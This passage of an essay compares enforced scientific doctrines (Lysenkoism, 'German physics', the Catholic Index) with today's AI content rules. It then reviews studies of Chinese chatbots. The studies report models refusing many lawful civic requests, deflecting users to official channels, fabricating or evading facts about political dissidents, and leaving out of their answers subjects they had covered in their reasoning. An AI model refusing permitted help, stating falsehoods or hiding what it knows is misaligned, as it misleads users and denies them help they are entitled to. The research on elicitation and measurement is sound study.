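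| Teachers dismissed in autumn 1948 | 127, including 66 professors | A specific count by the head of an official history commission, but without a total to compare it with |
| People dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership after the session | "Several thousand" | A round estimate that combines very different outcomes |

The often-repeated figure of more than 3,000 biologists dismissed or imprisoned in Lysenko's campaign combines people who lost a job with people who lost their freedom. Lysenko's victims are also difficult to separate from those of the wider terror. Allahverdyan (2020), in *The Soviet Science and the State Policy of Repressions*, stresses that Stalin's repression affected the whole of society, so some geneticists might have died regardless of their views on heredity. Vavilov's case is clearer because his accusers complained about his conduct in the scientific dispute.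 After 1948, dismissal was the usual punishment, though at least three scientists killed themselves.

Leningrad University resumed genetics lectures in 1955, and in 1963 one of its geneticists published the first genetics textbook since the ban. Moscow and other universities resumed teaching much later, according to *History of Leningrad Mathematics in the first half of the 20th century* (2018). Meanwhile, students in other countries were learning about the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick described in 1953. In 1961, while Lysenko still had Khrushchev's protection, the American biochemist Marshall Nirenberg announced the first deciphered "word" of the genetic code at a congress in Moscow.

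The ban lasted about 16 years, which is only a rough measure of how far Soviet genetics fell behind. Some laboratories reopened in the 1950s, which shortened the delay. But students who entered university in 1948 were in their mid-thirties by 1964, and many had never been taught genetics, so the shortage of trained people outlasted the ban.

The effect on food production is the least certain. The branching wheat did not produce the promised harvests, but this does not show that harvests were smaller than they would otherwise have been. To estimate the loss, a historian would have to know what farmers would have grown with better varieties and separate the effect of the varieties from those of weather, fertiliser and collective farming. Lysenko was president of the academy during the famine of 1946–47, but drought, war damage and the state's grain policy explain it much better than his theory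 does.

No one appears to have published a study comparing the careers or publications of Soviet biologists before and after 1948 with those of scientists in a field without such a ban. Such a study would be feasible in principle. In *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, Zakharov and Sonin (2024) did something similar for the Red Army. After controlling for rank and party history, they found that younger officers were much more likely to become victims of the 1937–38 purges, and they conclude that Stalin targeted the most competent. The ban's harm to individual biologists and to teaching is well established, but without a comparable study, its effect on the total output of Soviet biology is not.

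### Ideology, patronage and farm policy

Historians disagree about why the state backed a theory that did so badly. In his classic 1970 account, *The Lysenko Affair*, Joravsky emphasises terror and "bossism", the power of officials whom nobody could safely contradict. This explains why critics fell silent in the late 1930s, but it explains less well why respected scientists had helped Lysenko earlier, when opposing him was much safer.

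Roll-Hansen examines that earlier help in *Der Aufstieg des Lyssenkoismus* and argues that many scientists accepted the "practice criterion", which tested a theory by its practical success. In Soviet politics this came to mean quick economic success as judged by officials. If a farm chilled its seed and had a good harvest, the theory behind the chilling would pass, even though the cause might have been rain. A field trial would have planted treated and untreated seed side by side, so that both got the same rain.

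Marxist philosophy explains less of the Lysenko affair than one might expect. The historian Loren Graham argued in *Science and Philosophy in the Soviet Union* (1972) that Lysenko's biology did not follow from that philosophy, and a number of Soviet Marxists supported genetics in the 1920s. Stalin believed in the inheritance of acquired characteristics, but when he edited Lysenko's report in 1948, he removed some of its most explicitly class-based claims. Kojevnikov adds that the case was unusual. The Party boasted of five ideological successes in scholarship between 1947 and 1951, and the other four did less obvious harm. Physics largely escaped, partly because the state needed nuclear weapons.

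The order of events suggests that farm policy came before ideology. Officials promoted Lysenko because he promised grain, several years before he had a general theory of heredity. Ideology became more important once he could use it to present a disagreement about wheat as disloyalty to the state. That changed the penalty for disagreeing, which is why the dispute could continue in 1936 but not in 1948.

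### How genetics survived and returned

Some scientists continued to use genetics in secret. The wheat breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov's, publicly credited Lysenko's biology while relying on genetic methods, and he developed very productive varieties. Mark Tauger, writing in deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's collection, takes this as evidence that the campaign against genetics was less complete than historians had believed. But because Luk'ianenko hid his methods, officials could credit his wheat's success to Lysenko's theory.

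Others compromised, including Nikolai's brother Sergei Vavilov, a physicist and president of the Academy of Sciences, the country's main research body. He publicly endorsed Lysenko in 1948 but wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". In return for his endorsement, the Party let him carry out the academy's purge internally, and the academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

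Lysenko's political support began to weaken before Stalin died in 1953. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock, 2009) describes harsh criticism of him inside the Central Committee in Stalin's last years, and in 1952 a botanical journal published attacks on his ideas about species. Nikita Khrushchev, who emerged as leader after Stalin, gave him new protection in return for new promises about harvests.

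In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter to the Party leadership demanding an end to Lysenko's domination of biology. Three biologists wrote it and collected the signatures. The signatories included the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm and several leaders of the nuclear and space programmes. Their support mattered because the government could not replace the people who built its bombs the way it could replace geneticists with Lysenko's followers. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy the next year, though he remained Khrushchev's adviser.

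Physicists and chemists also sheltered geneticists. Genetics laboratories opened in the Academy of Sciences' physics institutes in 1956 and 1957, and Rapoport found a place at the academy's Institute of Chemical Physics. These institutes had their own budgets and directors, so Lysenko did not control who worked there. A new genetics institute opened in Novosibirsk under Nikolai Dubinin, one of Lysenko's leading opponents, but it was not entirely safe. *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008) recounts that in June 1959 Khrushchev praised Lysenko in a speech and reprimanded the academy's Siberian leaders for appointing Dubinin.

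Geneticists outside the Soviet Union had kept working and publishing, so Soviet biologists did not have to rediscover what they had missed. The countries that copied the Soviet doctrine abandoned it at different times. Hungarian scientists were openly criticising it in 1953, articles promoting it disappeared from Poland's mass media after 1956, and it lasted in Romania until the mid-1960s. The evidence about heredity was the same in all of them, so the differences in timing must have come largely from politics and institutions.

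Politics also decided the matter in Moscow, where scientists had long made the case against Lysenko but the state acted on it only after a change of leader. The Central Committee removed Khrushchev, Lysenko's protector, in October 1964, mostly for reasons unrelated to genetics. Genetics then returned to the curriculum, and in 1965 a commission of the Academy of Sciences inspected Lysenko's experimental farm and found that its records did not support his claims about cattle breeding.

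Even then the recovery was slow. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978, and Lysenko's followers kept posts in which they trained new students. An unofficial ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s. In *Lysenko unemployed*, Gordin (2018) therefore disputes the usual story of a rise and fall, and argues that a country has to dismantle the institutions of a discarded theory as well as the theory itself.

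### The features that did the damage

Five features of the Soviet system together turned one agronomist's mistake into a national one:

1. One compulsory answer to an empirical question. The Party took a side on whether plants inherit acquired characteristics, which experiments can settle. A state that imposes a moral or political value may do other kinds of harm, but it does not necessarily make scientists state something false about nature.

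2. Control of careers. Lysenko and his patrons decided who could run an institute, teach or keep a job. Researchers therefore had a reason to agree with him whether or not they believed him, and their agreement was no longer evidence that he was right.

3. Falsified feedback. Farms had reasons to report success, and breeders credited Lysenko's theory with results they had obtained by other methods. Even an official who sincerely wanted more grain would have had trouble finding out that the policy was failing.

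4. No exit. One state employed nearly all the country's scientists and restricted travel abroad, so a dismissed geneticist could rarely move to a competitor. Genetics recovered first where this control was incomplete, as in the physics institutes.

5. A ban on testing. After August 1948 biologists could not openly run or publish experiments meant to check the doctrine, and many had lost the laboratories and strains they needed. This made the other four features much harder to correct, because a decisive experiment can persuade people only if someone is free to do it and report the result.

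## Other enforced doctrines compared with today's AI rules

Lysenko's victory was an extreme case. Other governments, and the Catholic Church, have tried to settle scientific questions by authority. Some of these attempts damaged a few careers and soon failed, but one may have held back a country's scholarship for two centuries.

### "German physics" and the dismissals of 1933

The leaders of the "German physics" movement, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, had much better credentials than Lysenko, since both had won the Nobel Prize in Physics. They claimed that a scientist's race shows in the way he thinks, according to Scientific American's *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein’s "Jewish Science"*. They rejected relativity, quantum theory and later Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty relations (Wittich, 1994, *Werner Heisenberg und die „Deutsche Physik“*).

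Stark had backed Hitler early, and after 1933 the new government put him in charge of Germany's main research fund and its national physics laboratory. He also wanted control of university appointments and journals. In *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism*, Hoffmann and Walker (2004) recount how he announced his plans at a physics meeting in Würzburg in September 1933. Max von Laue had just given a talk there about the Church's persecution of Galileo, which invited comparison with Stark's campaign against Einstein. The society chose an industrial physicist as its next president instead of Stark, and nobody punished Laue. Stark had also made enemies among leading Nazis, and he lost the research fund by 1936 and the laboratory by 1939.

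The movement still did harm. In 1937 the SS weekly attacked Heisenberg as a "White Jew", and the Munich chair he had hoped to inherit went to Wilhelm Müller, a follower of Lenard. Ludwig Prandtl, a leading aeronautical researcher, appealed on Heisenberg's behalf to the SS chief, Heinrich Himmler, who cleared him in 1938. In 1942 Carl Ramsauer, by then president of the physical society, sent the education minister a memorandum really meant for the armed forces and the armaments ministry. He warned that Germany had lost its lead to the Americans, partly because it had neglected theoretical physics. Ramsauer was asking for money, so he had a motive to exaggerate the decline. But his argument suited a government at war, which needed working physics more than racially approved physics. His defense of the theories was also morally compromised, since he called the struggle against "the Jew Einstein"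 justified.

The dismissal of scientists caused losses that are easy to blame on "German physics". In 1933 the government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents, whatever they thought of relativity. About 15% of scientists at German and Austrian universities eventually lost their posts. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares departments that lost scientists with departments that did not. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings to wartime bombing lowered it by only 0.05. Waldinger found that the bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but the departments that lost scientists were still behind almost 50 years after the dismissals.

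These estimates measure the effect of a state removing scientists, which is a different policy from telling the remaining ones what to believe. They leave out most of the effect of "German physics", because the movement threatened departments both with and without dismissals. Waldinger's other studies suggest that the dismissals harmed students much more than the scientists who stayed. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger 2012) found no sign that those scientists became less productive when good colleagues in their own department left. *Quality matters* (Waldinger 2010), which studied the expulsion of mathematics professors, found that raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation made a doctoral student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal.

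No comparable estimate seems to exist for the doctrine itself. The dismissals probably did far more damage than the doctrine, because it never became compulsory and its chief promoter was losing power within three years.

### Soviet campaigns after 1948 and China's attack on relativity

Lysenko's success at the August 1948 session on biology encouraged imitators in other Soviet sciences. Physics came closest to holding a similar session. In December 1948 an organising committee began preparing a national conference for March 1949, at which speakers would condemn "idealism" in relativity and quantum mechanics. "Idealism" meant any suggestion that physical reality depends on the mind. The authorities cancelled the conference shortly before it was due to open.

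David Holloway gives the usual explanation in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the atomic project, asked its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, whether the two theories were really idealist. Kurchatov replied that giving them up would mean giving up the bomb. Stalin supposedly told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, since "we can always shoot them later". The story rests on later recollections, so the quotation may be invented, but the motive is believable. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August.

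In June 1951, a conference in Moscow condemned resonance theory, which the American chemist Linus Pauling had developed around 1930. Chemists draw molecules as atoms joined by single or double bonds, but no such drawing fits benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms whose bonds are all the same length. Pauling described the molecule as a blend of several drawings. Soviet critics objected that the separate drawings correspond to nothing real. Yakov Syrkin and Mirra Dyatkina, who had used the theory in a leading textbook, admitted errors. But the conference also rejected the alternative theory of Gennady Chelintsev, who had led the attack, so no one gained the kind of power over chemistry that Lysenko had over biology. Chemists could mostly continue the same quantum calculations as long as they avoided Pauling's language.

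Soviet attacks on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, were made mainly in print. Hostile articles began in 1950, and a philosophical dictionary of 1954 called the subject a reactionary pseudoscience. Slava Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002) shows that Soviet engineers were meanwhile building computers for military calculations. Three scientists defended cybernetics in the main philosophy journal in 1955, and by 1961 the Party was promising to use it throughout industry. The campaign probably delayed civilian uses of computers more than their construction.

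Soviet linguistics had a compulsory doctrine before genetics did. Nikolai Marr taught that all languages had developed from four primitive syllables and that language belongs to a social class rather than a nation. Yevgeny Polivanov, who criticised this theory publicly in 1929, lost his posts in Moscow, and the state shot him in 1938 on a charge of spying. Marr had died in 1934, but his followers continued to dominate the field. In May 1950, *Pravda* printed an attack on Marr by the Georgian linguist Arnold Chikobava, and on 20 June Stalin rejected Marr's theory in the same newspaper, writing that no science can flourish without a struggle of opinions. Linguists abandoned Marr almost at once and could again study how related languages descend from a common ancestor. The new official theory was better, but they were no freer to disagree with it, and they had to start citing Stalin as an authority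 on linguistics.

The Chinese attack on relativity came during the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1966–76 against supposed enemies of communism. In 1968 a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences began criticising Einstein's theory as bourgeois. Mao's aide Chen Boda, who fell from power in 1970, supported the group, and radicals in Shanghai joined in. When Fang Lizhi and his colleagues published a paper on big-bang cosmology in 1972, critics attacked it because Friedrich Engels had held that the universe is infinite. The campaign ended after Mao's death in 1976, and in 1979 Beijing officially celebrated Einstein's centenary.

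Chinese physics fell behind in those years, but the attack on relativity can explain only a small part of the decline. As in Germany, the state did more harm by removing teachers and students. Universities stopped admitting students for several years and did not restore competitive entrance examinations until 1977. Officials sent many academics to do manual labour, and mobs beat some to death.

### The Catholic Index and Italian scholars

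These campaigns were too short to show how censorship affects scholarship over several generations. The Catholic Church's Index of Prohibited Books ran from its first Roman edition in 1559 to its last in 1948. The best quantitative study of its effects is Blasutto and de la Croix's *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023). They identified 2,944 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities or academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's publications in WorldCat, a catalogue covering thousands of libraries, and looked up each name in the Index.

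The median Italian scholar of 1470–1539 has 93 publications in the catalogue, including later editions, compared with 27 for 1680–1749. In Great Britain and Ireland, the median rose from 77 to 137 over the same period. The censors had targeted the most prominent writers. Among scholars of 1470–1539, many of whom the Church censored after their deaths, the typical censored author has about 13 times as many publications as the typical scholar. By 1680–1749, the ratio was about six. Blasutto and de la Croix think that talented people had moved into safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, a capable mathematician in 17th-century Rome, gave up mathematics for church law.

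To estimate what would have happened without censorship, they built a model with two types of book, "compliant" and "revolutionary". Each generation reads some of both, keeps the best ideas it finds, adds new ones and writes its own books. Printers publish whichever type looks more valuable. If m is the revolutionary share of books in one generation and β is the fraction of revolutionary books that censors remove, their equations give the next generation's share, m′, as

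m′/(1 − m′) = (1 − β) × [m/(1 − m)]²

The square appears because a larger share helps revolutionary books in two ways. It reflects their higher value so far, and it means more of them are available to learn from.

In Blasutto and de la Croix's model, if there is no censorship, revolutionary books eventually take over when their share starts above 50% and disappear when it starts below. Censorship that removes a fraction β of these books raises the tipping point to 1/(2 − β). They estimate that β was 18%, which puts the tipping point at 55%, and that revolutionary books' share in 1470–1539 was 52%. Because that share was between 50% and 55%, censorship was enough to reverse the trend in the model, and the share fell to 29% by 1680–1749 instead of rising to 62%.

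They conclude that the average logarithm of a scholar's publications would have been 43% higher in 1680–1749 without censorship, 6.0 instead of 4.2. Because these are natural logarithms, the difference of 1.8 means about six times as many publications, not 43% more. Half the loss comes from the missing books and half from the shift of talent into compliant work. Other versions of the model give increases in the logarithm of between 27% and 59%. By comparison, the logarithm would have been only 12% higher if Italian incomes had not fallen.

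An effect this large calls for caution, because the uncensored Italy exists only in the model. The result is also sensitive to starting values because of the tipping point. If the revolutionary share had started at 57%, the same censorship would not have stopped its rise. Counts of later editions partly measure fame, since publishers have kept reprinting Galileo. The sample also includes lawyers, theologians and poets, so the estimate is not specifically about science. However, the model roughly reproduces Britain's rise when Blasutto and de la Croix set censorship to zero, adjust incomes and lower the initial stock of knowledge.

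*Science under Inquisition* (Dewitte, Drago and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion using data on 11,550 notable Europeans born between 1454 and 1618. It estimates that the Roman Inquisition, the network of church courts founded in 1542, reduced the share of notable Italians who went into science from 13.9% to 10.6%, a 24% drop. Scientists left, which deprived young Italians of teachers. Other countries gained the emigrants but lost more in the end, because Italy was producing fewer scientists who might have moved there anyway. This estimate also depends on a model, which assumes that the Inquisition's presence did not affect wages.

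In *The Cost of Orthodoxy*, Cox and Figueroa (2024) compared book production in eight European regions from 1470 to 1700. Where an inquisition was active, the share of books on science, medicine, mathematics and related subjects was 3.2 percentage points lower, compared with an average share of 4.8%. They found no clear effect on literature, which would explain how Spain could have a golden age of drama and painting while contributing little to the Scientific Revolution. In *The Counter-Reformation, Science, and Long-Term Growth*, Cabello (2024) found that Catholic and Protestant cities had similar trends in notable scientists per head until the Catholic authorities imposed intellectual controls. Science then collapsed in the Catholic cities and began to recover after the controls ended.

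Many historians doubt that the inquisitors were so effective, because the courts banned few scientific ideas and usually punished scientists mildly. Patricia Manning, quoted in the University of Kansas' *Scholar says censorship was constant struggle during Spanish Inquisition*, argues that Spain's inquisitors could not censor texts effectively and that banning texts made them more attractive. Cox and Figueroa answer that fear did more than punishment. Nobody had settled where magic ended and the study of nature began, so even careful researchers could not be sure what was safe. In biographies of 411 Spanish authors, they found that close contact between scholars fell abruptly after a crackdown in 1559. But the crackdown combined book bans with executions and a ban on attending most foreign universities, so the drop does not show what a list of forbidden books alone would have done.

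### Why some fields escaped

Physics survived under both Stalin and Hitler partly because the state needed it. Need alone was not enough to protect a science, since the Soviet state needed grain at least as badly as it needed bombs. But failure was easier to see in physics than in agriculture. A bomb designed on false physics does not explode. A poor wheat harvest can have many causes, including the weather, so Lysenko's failures took years to expose. Marr's linguistics never had to pass a practical test, so nothing forced the state to correct it until Stalin intervened.

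Scholars' freedom to leave is harder to classify as a protection. It saved the lives of many German scientists and kept their work going elsewhere, but studies by Waldinger and by Dewitte and colleagues show that departures deepened the loss at home. Shelter inside a country, such as the physics institutes that took in Soviet geneticists, did more to help that country's own science.

Soviet physics and mathematics are the best evidence that ideological control does not always ruin research. Soviet physicists won Nobel Prizes in 1958, 1962, 1964 and 1978, and mathematicians such as Andrei Kolmogorov and Israel Gelfand were among the most influential of the century. They worked in a country with censored newspapers, compulsory courses in Marxism and severe limits on travel. The secret police also held the physicist Lev Landau for a year, and the state shot Matvei Bronstein, a pioneer of quantum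 gravity, in 1938.

This is partly because the Party never made a particular answer compulsory in physics or mathematics for long. Researchers had to say the right things about Marx in a preface, but could then get on with their equations. Mathematics also needed little money and was difficult for a censor to judge. Control of other fields may have strengthened it too, since a gifted student who wanted to avoid lying had good reason to choose mathematics over history or economics, much as Ricci chose church law over mathematics. The number who did so is unknown. A country can therefore have excellent mathematics but a poor understanding of its own past, and counting its prizes would not reveal the problem.

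### Where the comparison with AI rules holds

The table sets today's content mandates beside the five features that made the Soviet case so damaging.

| Feature | Soviet genetics, 1948–64 | China's AI rules | US purchasing rules | Bans on specific falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory answer to a factual question | Yes, on heredity | Partly: official accounts of politics and history, but no doctrine in natural science | No fixed answers, though the limits of "ideological" content are vague | One claim forbidden, the rest open |
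| Control of careers | Dismissal for dissent | No power over scholars' jobs; companies need approval | No power over scholars' jobs; vendors can lose contracts | Criminal penalties can reach individual authors |
| Falsified feedback | Farms and breeders reported false successes | Likely: developers can train on the test questions | Possible: vendors supply much of the evidence | Little |
| No exit | One state employed nearly all scientists | Hard for the public, easier for institutions with their own models | Other buyers can choose freely | Books, archives and foreign models remain |
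| Ban on testing | Yes | No general ban; in-house research is exempt | No; agencies may ask for test results | No, but publishing the forbidden claim is an offence |

The clearest difference is in the control of careers. The Chinese and American rules apply to products and contracts, so a geneticist in Shanghai or Chicago can disagree with a chatbot without losing a laboratory. Bans on falsehoods are the exception, because the criminal laws behind them apply to people as well as machines. Robert Faurisson, a literature lecturer at Lyon, was convicted of Holocaust denial under French law in 1991 and lost his chair. Of the three, narrow bans are therefore the closest in form to the Soviet case, though the claim they protect had survived decades of open research, while Lysenko's theory had failed its tests.

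Today's AI rules also cover different subjects. China's deal mostly with politics, history and public order, and none of the rules prescribes what a model says about genes or gravity. The Chinese government wants to lead in AI, so it needs models that are good at science and engineering. If a rule made a model worse at writing code, programs would crash and customers would leave. Technical work is therefore in much the same position as Soviet physics, where failure had quick and serious consequences. An evasive answer about the famine under Mao causes no such failure, so the history of modern China is closer to the position of Soviet linguistics under Marr. But the AI rules are only a small part of the pressure on Chinese historians. Since 2021 the country's criminal law has allowed up to three years in prison for defaming "heroes and martyrs".

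For ordinary readers, the Index is a better comparison than Lysenko, because a content rule also restricts the supply of material that people learn from, and most of them never face a threat. If the model of Blasutto and de la Croix is right, removing a modest share of that supply can matter a great deal when the next generation builds on what is left. But two of its assumptions fit chatbots badly. It assumes that readers have few substitutes for a missing book, as in 17th-century Padua, while most people today can also use libraries, websites and other AI models. In China there are fewer substitutes because the state also censors the internet. The model also assumes that readers go on to write the next generation's books, which few chatbot users do.

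In one way, censorship is harder to detect in a restricted chatbot than it was under the Index. The Church printed its list, so anyone could see which books it had banned. In 1627 Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, recommended the Index as a guide to books worth buying. No such list exists for a chatbot's omissions, so a user can't look up which fact is missing from a smooth answer, and a user who gets a connection error may blame the network. One developer's decision to omit a fact can also affect millions of people at once, whereas Soviet officials had to withdraw textbooks from schools and libraries across the country.

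The American phrase "unsolicited ideological content" is vague, like the boundary that troubled Spanish scholars. Its effect is probably much weaker, because an American vendor fears losing a contract whereas a Spanish astronomer feared being burned at the stake, though the vendor also gives up much less by staying silent.

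## What models say on restricted subjects

There is no list of what a chatbot leaves out, so researchers have to question it and compare its answers with the record. Several groups have tested Chinese models this way, and the results leave little doubt that these models withhold facts about Chinese politics and sometimes state falsehoods. It is harder to establish how much of this comes from the government's rules.

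### Refusals and wrong answers

Pan and Xu took their 145 questions from events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese state had blocked individually. Each question asks the model to introduce a person, event, law or organisation. They put all 145 questions to nine models in random order and repeated this in 100 separate conversations (fewer with Ernie Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu), because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

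When questioned in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Refusal rates for the five American models ranged from zero, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, to 2.8%, for an "uncensored" version of Llama 2. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements such as the Tiananmen protests, then on ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans. It rarely refused questions about China's leaders, its policies or older historical events, and the other Chinese models showed much the same pattern. A general tendency to avoid politics would not explain this pattern, since it would also lead to refusals on Xi Jinping.

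Pan and Xu also measured how often an answer was completely inaccurate, meaning that it failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The rate ranged from about 8% to 22% for the Chinese models, with DeepSeek the worst, and from 6% to 10% for the GPT models.

The difference in error rates is less clear than the difference in refusals. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were only about two percentage points worse than GPT-3.5, which could be chance, and BaiChuan refused so many questions that it had fewer opportunities to be wrong. Models also produce false information about little-known people without censorship, and the GPT models' error rates give a rough idea of how often. DeepSeek's error rate of 22% is well above theirs.

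The completely inaccurate answers followed three patterns:

- Refutation disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that "no official information" in China described him that way, and added that China is a country ruled by law.
- Avoidance leaves out the main point, as in the answer about internet censorship that never mentioned the Great Firewall.
- Fabrication puts something false in its place. The model that turned Liu Xiaobo into a Japanese weapons scientist had been asked about him as a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize.

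A user could recognise the first pattern as a political answer, but the others are harder to spot for anyone who doesn't already know the facts.

Pan and Xu also found that the Chinese models gave shorter answers, but this is weak evidence of censorship. When they excluded refusals, ChatGLM averaged 447 Chinese characters, more than GPT-4's 390 or so. GPT-4o, which wrote nearly 1,000, accounts for much of the remaining difference between the two groups.

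The figures may understate what people in China experience, because the researchers mostly queried the models through developer interfaces. When they tried the services by hand, Ernie Bot responded to some questions by suggesting a change of topic and then erasing the conversation.

### Why the gap is not proof

Pan and Xu's checks on language and on less sensitive questions suggest that Chinese training text, tight budgets and different customers do not fully explain the gap in refusals. Neither check is decisive. For instance, a model asked in English can draw on foreign newspapers and encyclopedias, but its developers can filter English text too.

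The 30 less sensitive questions concern subjects that people in China can discuss publicly, such as Xi Jinping, the law against domestic violence and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The researchers checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each. The Chinese and American models gave answers of similar length to these questions, except that GPT-4o's were longer.

The 30 questions are an imperfect control, though. Many of them concern famous people and national laws, while the other 115 include questions about local events, such as a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu, on which any model would have less information. The researchers also sorted the questions partly by their own judgement. They classed the famine of around 1960 as less sensitive, but not the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that caused it.

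Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved causation, and even a better set of questions would not prove it, because no one randomly chose which companies the rules would apply to.

The sample is also old, with seven of the nine models dating from 2023 and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o from 2025. BaiChuan's 60% was measured two years before China's current testing standard, which limits wrongful refusals, took effect. The sample is good evidence about the first generation of regulated chatbots but a poor guide to how often Chinese models refuse now.

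### Changing only the country

In September 2026 Liu and colleagues published tests of newer models. The tests avoid most of these problems by comparing each model with itself. Liu and colleagues wrote requests from an ordinary citizen on 18 policy topics, such as the minimum wage and press registration. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the cities and the name of the government. The citizen either supported or opposed the policy, and wanted help either with solitary research and writing or with organising other people. This made 18 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 216 requests, all for lawful and peaceful activities.

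The four main Chinese models, from the Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families, refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign country and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. General caution cannot explain the difference, because the task was the same.

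The political direction of a request mattered less than whether it involved organising people. The table shows how often the Chinese models refused in English, averaged over the three settings.

| | Research or writing alone | Organising other people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused more than half the requests for help organising people in support of the government. They helped more often when one person wanted to criticise the government than when a group wanted to praise it. Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that could help people act together. Asking for help with a non-political community event raised refusals by only 8 points, compared with 27 for political activity, so organising alone does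 not fully explain the refusals.

Still, the models refused 42% of the requests that opposed the government without organising anyone. When asked only to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly labelled them as not mobilising people 95% of the time. They could draw the distinction, but their refusals didn't follow it closely. This could be because developers feared punishment for allowing too much, or because the models' general safety training had spread to anything that looks sensitive.

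Chinese regulation may not be the only reason Chinese models refuse requests set in China. American models also refused 22.9% of these requests and almost none of the others, perhaps because organising a protest in China can put the user in danger. A Chinese model with no mandate might be just as cautious. The gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and the others was 62 points for Chinese models and 23 points for American models, a difference of about 39 points. This comparison is rough and covers four models from each country, but it suggests that ordinary caution about China explains a good part of the Chinese models' refusals, though not most of them.

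Liu and colleagues also show that a comparison between countries can mislead because it can depend on one or two models. In a separate test, they gave eight models 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections, and 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The increase in refusals from non-political to political requests was 18.4 points greater among the Chinese models than among the American ones. But when the researchers reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" to the models in every possible way, about a quarter of the arrangements gave a difference at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the difference became −0.9 points. Pan and Xu found a much larger gap in refusals, but their Chinese models also differed from one another by 50 points.

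The restrictions took a different form in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues repeated the 216 requests in Chinese, requests that involved organising people still raised refusals by about as much as in English, but the gap in refusals between requests about China and those about foreign countries was 42 points smaller. Instead, the models deflected in 23% of their answers, compared with 2% in English, by referring the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help without openly declining. If deflections are counted as failures to help, the gap widens again but remains smaller than in English.

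These are requests for assistance, so the results are stronger evidence about what models will help people do than about which facts models will state. The refusal rates also include blocks by the provider's own platform, so they don't separate restrictions in the weights from restrictions in the surrounding software.

### Whether the knowledge is missing or hidden

A model that gives a false answer about Tiananmen Square may never have learned the facts, or it may have learned them and then learned not to state them. The difference matters to anyone who uses a downloaded copy, because further training can bring out facts the model already learned, but they would have to supply any missing ones from another source.

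In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden knowledge in two Qwen3 models. They generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, the banned religious movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They kept the 100 that the larger model answered least accurately and used ten of those to prepare their methods. They checked answers to the other 90 against more than 1,500 facts.

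Both models often stated falsehoods on these questions but occasionally answered correctly. When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, the larger model usually praised the government for protecting them but sometimes described the restrictions. A model is unlikely to produce a specific, accurate account by luck, so the information was probably in its weights all along.

The models could also recognise many of their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the restricted models did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an American model that answers such questions freely. This is hard to explain if the models had learned only the official version.

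The researchers then altered the smaller model using no material on the restricted subjects. The share of facts it got right over ten attempts at each question rose from 26% to 73%. The additional facts must have come from what it had already learned. But no method they tried removed all the false answers.

The researchers chose questions that Qwen answers badly, so their results don't measure how often it misleads people in general. They drew the facts from GPT-4.1 mini's answers and had another American model check them. A mistake common to American models could therefore count as a fact, though this risk is small for events as well documented as the Tiananmen protests.

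Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, provide a different kind of evidence. In early 2025, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 subjects that Chinese censors had suppressed. Only 12 (1.9%) produced an error or an empty reply. But for another 72 (11.1%), the written reasoning contained key words from the question and the final answer contained none. This happened with none of the 20 comparison subjects unrelated to China. Counting words is a crude method, since an answer can discuss a protest without using the word, but it does catch cases where the model covered the subject in its reasoning and left it out of its answer.

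One of the four models that Frank studied most closely, unlike the other three, substituted the wrong historical events 72% of the time after Frank removed the internal signal associated with politically sensitive subjects. Frank thinks the model's factual knowledge and its restrictions had become entangled, so that removing the restrictions damaged the knowledge.

Models' knowledge of famous subjects is therefore mostly hidden, but information about local events may be missing from the training text. Foreign websites cover Tiananmen Square at length, so a developer would struggle to keep it out of that text. Censors deleted posts about the protest in Pantu, and almost no trace of it may remain. If a chatbot had no information about Pantu, the cause would be decades of internet censorship, and a developer could not restore the missing information even by ignoring every AI rule.

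### From refusal to reframing

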